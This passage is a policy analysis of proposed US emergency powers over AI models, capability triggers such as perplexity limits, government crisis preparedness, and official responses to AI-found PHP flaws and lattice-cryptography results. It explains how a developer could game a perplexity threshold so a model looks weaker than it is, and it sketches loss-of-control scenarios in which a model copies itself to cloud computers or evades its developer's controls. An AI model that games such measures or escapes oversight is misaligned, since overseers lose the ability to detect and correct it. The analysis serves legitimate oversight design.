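An emergency order would come in two stages, provisional and final. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there is no time for this, the Secretary can skip it but must explain why in writing. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. A decision is due within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can replace it with a final order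 only by making a full written finding. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the current facts.

Every order must state the conditions that would end it. An order can apply only to particular users, purposes or channels, so an official worried about hacking could restrict that use and leave others available. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Violations could bring penalties of $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to 10 years in prison.

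The expiry date would have made no difference in the case of the order against Anthropic. A provisional order issued on 12 June would have lapsed on 27 July, almost four weeks after Lutnick actually lifted the restrictions. The conditions for ending the order would have mattered more, because Anthropic would have known what to fix, and if it had applied for release on the first day, Lutnick would have had to answer by 26 June.

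The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop officials from improvising other methods, but an official could avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited in June concerned use by foreign military intelligence services. Under the bill, he could have argued that he issued his order because of that danger, and a court would then have had to decide what his real reason was.

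An online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, argues that the bill would require developers to tell the government a lot but let it act only on large events. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident involve no harm. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which would help fill the gap in the state laws. But the government could restrict a model only for dangers involving more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. For smaller dangers, it could do little more than demand a new assessment from the largest developers.

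### The Senate draft, the November outline and the calendar

Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block a model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing a September Reuters report, says the bill would also create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not published the bill's text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should test the models.

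On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their own plan (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It was an outline for future legislation, at an earlier stage than the two July bills.

| Measure | What allows an order | Who gives it | When it expires | Court review | Status in early December 2026 |
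|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk or a breach of duties | European Commission | No fixed date | EU courts | Enforceable since 2 August |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No fixed date | Within 60 days of the order | Introduced in July; not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | After 45 days, then every 90 | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | Introduced in July; not law |
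| Senate draft | A model judged unsafe | Undecided in September | Unpublished | Federal court | Not law |

The two House bills would work badly together. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law would authorize a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no authority to shut down a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

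None of these proposals was close to becoming law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes the Speaker, Mike Johnson, who said that AI companies could regulate themselves, and President Trump, who called the warnings about AI a "hoax". It also describes a bill from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a testing programme in the Energy Department. Thune was unsure whether even his own bill would make progress. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

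### What should set off the power

A trigger based on an incident, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, should cause few false alarms if officials read the definition sensibly. But like CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, it does not protect the first victims. The catalogue can still protect everyone else, but if a model can cause a disaster on its first serious misuse, there may be little left to prevent once the trigger is met.

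The FRONTIER Act applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It adds duties for "large" developers, which have over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, have further duties. Like other compute thresholds, these help officials decide which developers to watch, but they don't help them decide when to act.

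The FRONTIER Act also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. Officials do need to be able to raise them, because ordinary developers will eventually reach them with harmless models. But as algorithms improve, a developer could reach a dangerous ability with less computation and fall outside the law, and officials could do nothing about it without a new act of Congress. They should also be able to lower the thresholds when a dangerous ability takes less computation to reach.

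In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using third-party assessment as the trigger. The FRONTIER Act includes a version of this, which would require very large developers to retain an independent verification organisation, an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, and give it access to their confidential records at any time. If the assessor decides that "emergent model capabilities" have invalidated an earlier favourable report, it would have to tell the government within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

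This is the closest thing in the bills to a trigger for a capability jump. If an assessor reached both conclusions on 1 March, the Secretary would know by 4 March, whereas under the existing state laws the news might arrive in June. However, the deadline runs from when the assessor reaches a conclusion, which could be weeks after the developer first sees a worrying test result.

Assessors would also have mixed incentives. Because the developer hires them, they have a reason to be lenient. But an assessor loses its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix. That gives it a reason to flag every possible fault. It is hard to predict which incentive would be stronger.

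The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions whether private assessors are needed when there are only about five frontier laboratories. A government body might be faster and more independent. The paper discusses a framework that would give this role to CAISI. CAISI's evaluation before release would be compulsory, but CAISI could not block the release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. With a $10 million budget, CAISI could easily miss one. A safer rule would let officials extend the deadline once, for a few days, if the first tests had found something alarming.

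### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of trigger on 30 November. Leading developers would agree on a series of limits, which would change over time, on how far AI may surpass human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure, which is how well a model predicts text.

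Before each word in a passage, a language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. For a passage of n words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model reads four words, to which it had assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The product of these is 1/64, so the model's perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely words. A better model that gave all four words a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2. Because a lower perplexity means better predictions, a limit would bar a developer from going below a set perplexity without showing that it has adequate safeguards.

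A perplexity limit has some advantages. Developers can measure perplexity throughout training, it usually improves smoothly, and nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous skill to test for. The limit could therefore make a developer stop and check the model before anyone had noticed a new ability.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

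The first and third objections are closely related. With reinforcement learning, a model can get much better at solving problems without getting better at predicting ordinary text. If Altman and Brockman's limit applied only to perplexity, a developer close to the limit could keep improving its model through reinforcement learning. The gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3 shows how large such gains can be. The limit is supposed to slow the field down, but it might mainly change how developers train their models and make perplexity a less informative measure.

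Perplexity would be easy to game. Suppose the better model in the example moved a fifth of the probability of each correct word to many unlikely words. The probability of each correct word would fall from 0.5 to 0.4, and the model's perplexity would rise from 2 to 2.5. The correct word could still be the most probable one every time, so the model would look weaker but could still write the same programs.

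Even honest developers could get different perplexities for equally good models, because models split text into chunks in different ways. If two models both give a passage a total probability of 1/64, but one splits it into four chunks and the other into six, the first has a perplexity of 2.83 per chunk and the second has a perplexity of 2. An agreement would have to specify the text and a common unit of measurement, such as characters.

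Perplexity can also mislead when used to compare models with people. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even fairly small language models of the time. By that standard, AI passed human ability years before it could do most human jobs. Altman and Brockman would therefore need other evidence to decide what each level of perplexity means in practice.

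Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only trigger. Perplexity could still be a useful extra check, like a compute threshold. An unexpected fall would be a good reason to run more dangerous-capability tests, but regulators should not treat an unremarkable figure as evidence that a model is safe.

### Could a government carry out its own order?

Officials can make little use of legal power if they do not know whom to call. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) examines what governments would need to be able to do in an AI crisis. One of its examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Someone would have to detect it, an agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the cloud company cut the model off.

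The study covers four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, the team picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm and whether the AI acts without human approval, and looked for scenarios to fit the eight possible combinations. It aimed for variety rather than likelihood because governments that prepare only for the most probable crisis often face a different one. Britain, for example, had put pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register for years before COVID-19.

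The team then listed 65 response capabilities, each of which pairs an action with a target. Those it names include:

- mobilising government institutions
- acting jointly with other countries
- containing or cutting off a model, its deployment, the computing power it runs on or the infrastructure it uses
- verifying what developers report.

Other actions include detection, monitoring, repairing damage and restoring services. For each scenario, the raters asked whether a capability was needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored each capability's effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

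Mobilising institutions and acting with other countries help a little in almost every scenario, and they ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities. The order changed when the team counted only measures that would decisively change the outcome without severe side effects. Containing a model's deployment met that test in 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions met it in 4%.

In the scenarios, governments were less able to improvise a response to a loss of control than to a cyberattack. The gap between what was required and what a government could put together in time was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were essential, which suggests that a government with half of them might be little better off than one with none.

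These numbers are very tentative. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating itself. Mengesha and colleagues call the figures illustrative and say that the method does not specify triggers. Their most useful advice, which does not depend on the numbers, is that governments should choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis in advance and check that it has working contacts with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. In the United States, the two House bills would give the lead to different departments.

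### Arbitrary power and no power

People who fear having too little power to stop AI have a good argument for acting early. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett (2026) explains that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, a government may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. Barnett concludes that governments should secure the ability to restrain AI early, even if they do not yet want to use it.

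But the powers Barnett describes would reach far beyond one model. The regime would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training above a certain amount of computation and restrict research that makes AI more efficient. To enforce the research restrictions, governments might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Such powers would trouble anyone worried about arbitrary power, especially after the order in June. When Trump said in September that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!", he did not say which laws he meant or what limits he thought they had.

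Several safeguards can limit officials without slowing an emergency order, so the two fears conflict less than they seem to. Requiring written reasons is the easiest example. If a danger is too urgent for a full explanation, an official can stop the model with a one-paragraph explanation and supply the rest within days. Having to write down what would end the order also forces officials to decide what they are afraid of, which they had not clearly done in June. The FRONTIER Act handles written reasons well, while the AI Kill Switch Act provides for an explanation only to Congress.

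Expiry dates limit the harm from mistaken orders, and if officials can renew an order on new evidence, they can keep it in force against a real danger. The FRONTIER Act's first period of 45 days is too long, because a mistaken order that runs for all of it does about six times as much harm as one that lapses after a week. When the danger is real, weekly renewal requires only some paperwork from officials. A week may be too short to finish testing a complicated model, but officials need only enough results to justify another week.

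The AI Kill Switch Act provides better court review than the FRONTIER Act, though its other safeguards are weaker. It lets a company go to the appeals court as soon as it receives an order. The FRONTIER Act bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the company claims a constitutional violation. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse after 45 days, there may never be a final order to challenge. An official could use this to keep a model offline for six weeks on poor evidence.

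The bar on early challenges presumably exists because a judge who knows little about AI might release a dangerous model after hearing one side's experts for an afternoon. It would be better to allow an early challenge but keep the order in force until the judge rules, with a high standard for lifting it. Both bills already keep orders in force during a challenge. A judge could also examine secret evidence in private, which would deal with some of the NSA's reasons for secrecy.

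Emergency orders need a different expiry rule when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. If an order against a hosted model lapses too soon, officials can issue another, but no later order can undo publication. In this case only, the order should probably stay in force until the tests are complete, with a firm deadline for the tests that a judge can enforce.

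## Official warnings after AI found flaws in software and cryptography, October to December 2026

Officials can also address the weaknesses a model finds without restricting the model, as they did twice in late 2026. In October they told organisations to patch or disconnect systems running PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. In early December they gave advice on encryption after an AI model produced new results in cryptography.

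### An old worry becomes a working attack

PHP's developers had worried about one of the two flaws since 2024, when one developer noticed it while fixing another problem from an outside audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Someone sketched a possible attack, but nobody found a way to carry it out. Every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

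PHP limits the memory that each request to a server can use. One flaw occurs if a request reaches this limit at a particular moment. PHP can then leave incomplete data behind and later treat it as complete. The other flaw occurs after a fatal error, when PHP may keep pointing to memory from an earlier request. Under certain conditions, an attacker without a password can use either flaw to run code on the server.

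On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet. This OpenAI programme gives open-source projects access to cybersecurity models that are not on general sale, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026). On 11 August a Calif researcher reported a way to run code through the memory-limit flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. On 24 August the security company Wiz reported more ways to attack the flaw.

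People and models shared this work, so it is unclear what a model could have done alone. The case does show that old reports of flaws can become more important when exploit-building improves. Many software projects have set such reports aside because nobody could turn the flaw into an attack. When a model gets much better at building exploits, a supervisor could advise those projects on the same day to reopen the reports.

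The near-simultaneous reports also suggest that such flaws may not stay secret for long. If attackers had a 3% chance of finding the flaw each week, they would have a 26% chance of finding it during a ten-week embargo. But Calif and OpenAI were examining PHP under the same programme, so their overlap probably exaggerates how quickly an outsider would find the same flaw.

### The leak and the patch

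PHP's developers planned to release the fix on 22 October. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the person responsible had not known about the restrictions. Five hours after the numbers appeared, Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. It deleted the video, but copies spread.

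The foundation brought the release forward by only one day because distributors, which package PHP for most users, were not ready. An immediate release would have let attackers study the fix before many users could install it.

Early on 21 October the distributor Chainguard published the fix anyway. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of exploitation justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that the reports do not hold up, but Lorenc's reason has some support. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). However, Chainguard's early release protected only its own users and gave attackers a head start against everyone else.

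The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Critical security issue affecting PHP* before the official patch came out. The notice gave the patch's scheduled hour of release and advised organisations to find and monitor their PHP systems, and to consider going offline if they could not update at once. The NSA published a five-sentence notice and a fuller one on 21 October. The fuller notice recommended taking a system offline if an immediate update was not feasible (NSA, 2026).

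CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, gave more flexible advice. It asked organisations to consider isolating internet-facing applications and listed more than a dozen temporary protections (Rijo, 2026, *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code*).

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

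### Was it an overreaction?

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that by late October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass exploitation. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the embargo, which largely held until the last two days, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. As with Log4j, a quiet outcome does not show whether the response was good or the danger was exaggerated.

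The advice is easier to judge by what officials knew at the time. Under the rule for acting under uncertainty, closing a website is worthwhile when the probability of a break-in exceeds the cost of closing divided by the loss it prevents. For an online shop that would lose 1 by closing for a day and 100 in a break-in, the threshold is 1%. With a video of the attack in circulation and a patch about to reveal the flaw, the shop could reasonably have put its risk at 1% or more. Closing for a day was therefore a sensible precaution for many sites, even if nothing happened to them.

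The same advice, "offline until fixed", suits old systems badly. If the shop had to close for 60 days to replace its software, the break-even probability would be 60%. PHP's developers issued patches only for version 8.2 and later, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive one. Greig cites a separate count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer get updates. Owners of these outdated systems could be offline for months if they followed the advice, and many would probably ignore it. CERT-EU's list of temporary protections was more useful to them.

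*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws in November, one of them left by an incomplete repair of the flaws patched on 21 October. The PHP Foundation reports that between July and the October release, PHP's security team had already published 15 CVEs and screened out over 100 other reports that were mistaken, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

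### A new attack on lattice cryptography

Most public-key encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Governments are replacing it with methods meant to resist quantum computers, many of them based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and these methods use grids with hundreds of dimensions. A typical problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given location, using a description of the grid that makes this hard. Designers often add a repeating structure to the lattice, which makes keys smaller but may also give attackers a pattern to exploit.

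On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal Claude model had found. One describes an attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential.

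For a problem of size n = 1,024, an algorithm that needs n³ steps takes about a billion steps. One that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10^308, which is too many for any computer. A simple quasi-polynomial formula, n raised to the power log₂ n, gives 2^100, or about 10^30, which is far fewer but still too many to be practical. These formulas only illustrate the idea, and the number of steps the real algorithm needs depends on its details.

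In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main US lattice standards for exchanging keys and signing data. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant methods. On 3 December NIST, which publishes the standards, said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

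The program Lean had checked the proofs from Anthropic's model step by step, so the panel could concentrate on what the proofs meant for real systems. Those who faced a similar scare in April 2024 lacked this advantage. Yilei Chen, a cryptographer, had posted a quantum algorithm for an important lattice problem, and for eight days nobody knew whether it was right, until two researchers found an error that invalidated the result.

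NIST needs to review its confidence regularly because the panel expects better attacks, and a trigger would help. NIST rates the weakest version of ML-KEM as at least as hard to break as AES-128, a widely used cipher. It could commit to reviewing that version if the best published estimate of how hard it is to break came within a set margin of that level, and to withdrawing it if the estimate fell below.

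### A warning without the evidence

In the same week, US officials urged organisations to switch to the new methods faster because of other discoveries, still unpublished, about cryptography now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and Britain's NCSC said the discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

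Anthropic's attack raises doubts about the replacement methods, while the unpublished discoveries raise doubts about the methods being replaced. The two are easy to confuse, and someone who did so might put off the switch, contrary to the advice of both the panel and the officials. Many systems can reduce both risks by combining an old method with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If each method had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%.

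Officials can have good reason to hurry people even without an immediate threat, because spies can copy encrypted data now and read it later. The researcher Michele Mosca proposed that an organisation is already late if the years its data must stay secret, plus the years it needs to switch encryption methods, exceed the years until attackers can break the old one. A hospital whose records must stay secret for 10 years and which needs 5 years to switch is in time if the break is 16 years away. If a discovery cuts that to 12 years, the hospital is three years late, even though nobody can read its encrypted records yet.

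The public still has to take the discovery on trust, and US cryptographic advice has a mixed record. In 2006 NIST published a standard for random numbers that included a method the NSA had promoted. It withdrew the method in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built in a back door. When the NSA announced in 2015 that it would move to quantum-resistant methods, it gave so little explanation that Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes wrote a paper, *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, on the competing theories about its motives.

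Confirmation from a second government is useful, but Britain and the United States share intelligence closely, so it is not fully independent. A better check would be to show the evidence in confidence to a few respected cryptographers outside government, who could then say publicly whether the advice was proportionate.

Officials could prove that they can break an encryption method, without revealing how, by recovering a random message that outsiders had encrypted with a new key. But hostile governments would also learn that the attack works, and the demonstration would be impossible if the discovery only weakened the encryption without making it practical to break.

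The advice was to speed up a switch that organisations already had to make, so following it does them little harm if the warning is wrong. A secret reason can justify a request like that much more easily than it can justify switching off a company's product.

### Why a warning was enough

The table counts days from Calif's report on 11 August for PHP, and from Anthropic's publication on 30 November for the lattice results.

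| Step | PHP flaws | Lattice results |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Between day −12 and day 0, during the audit | Before day 0 |
| Private notice | Day 0, to PHP's developers | Probably before day 0, to the panel |
| Expert assessment | Day 0 (OpenAI) and day 13 (Wiz) | Day 0 |
| Public notice | Day 70, after the leak | Day 0 |
| Official advice | Day 70 or 71 (NCSC), day 71 (NSA and CERT-EU) | Day 3 |

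The panel's assessment is dated November, so the public could read an independent judgement on the day Anthropic published. In the PHP case, the public had a wrong severity score and a leaked video before it had full official advice. Agencies could avoid this by drafting their advice when an embargo begins, so that it is ready if there is a leak.

In both cases, a remedy was also ready or nearly ready. PHP's developers had 70 days to write and test a patch, and NIST had published ML-KEM and ML-DSA in 2024, along with a signature standard that does not depend on lattices. It was already clear that NIST was responsible for the encryption standards and PHP's developers for the patch.

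Whether officials should restrict a model depends heavily on whether a fix is ready. In the invented case used earlier, suspending a model did 9 units of good if the danger was real and 1 unit of harm if it was not, and a warning did 0.1 units of harm. If a fix is ready and the warning alone does 8 units of good, suspension is better only if the probability of danger exceeds 47%. If nobody can do much with the warning and it does only 0.5 units of good, that threshold drops to about 10%.

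A biological ability would usually be closer to the second case. Even the record-breaking COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisations, and distributing a vaccine takes more time. Experts would also find the danger harder to confirm, because no program can check a recipe for a pathogen the way Lean checks a proof, and laboratory tests take weeks and can be dangerous.

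Part of the problem can be patched. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins to evade the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They told the suppliers privately, helped improve the software and restricted access to the most sensitive data. The improved software caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work. But screening protects people only from attackers who order DNA from a company that screens.

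A public warning would achieve even less against a model that could copy itself to other computers or evade its developer's controls, because only the developer and the cloud companies could stop it. They might have only hours to act. Officials would need the lead agency and working contacts that Mengesha and colleagues recommend, as well as outside experts who already had access to the model.
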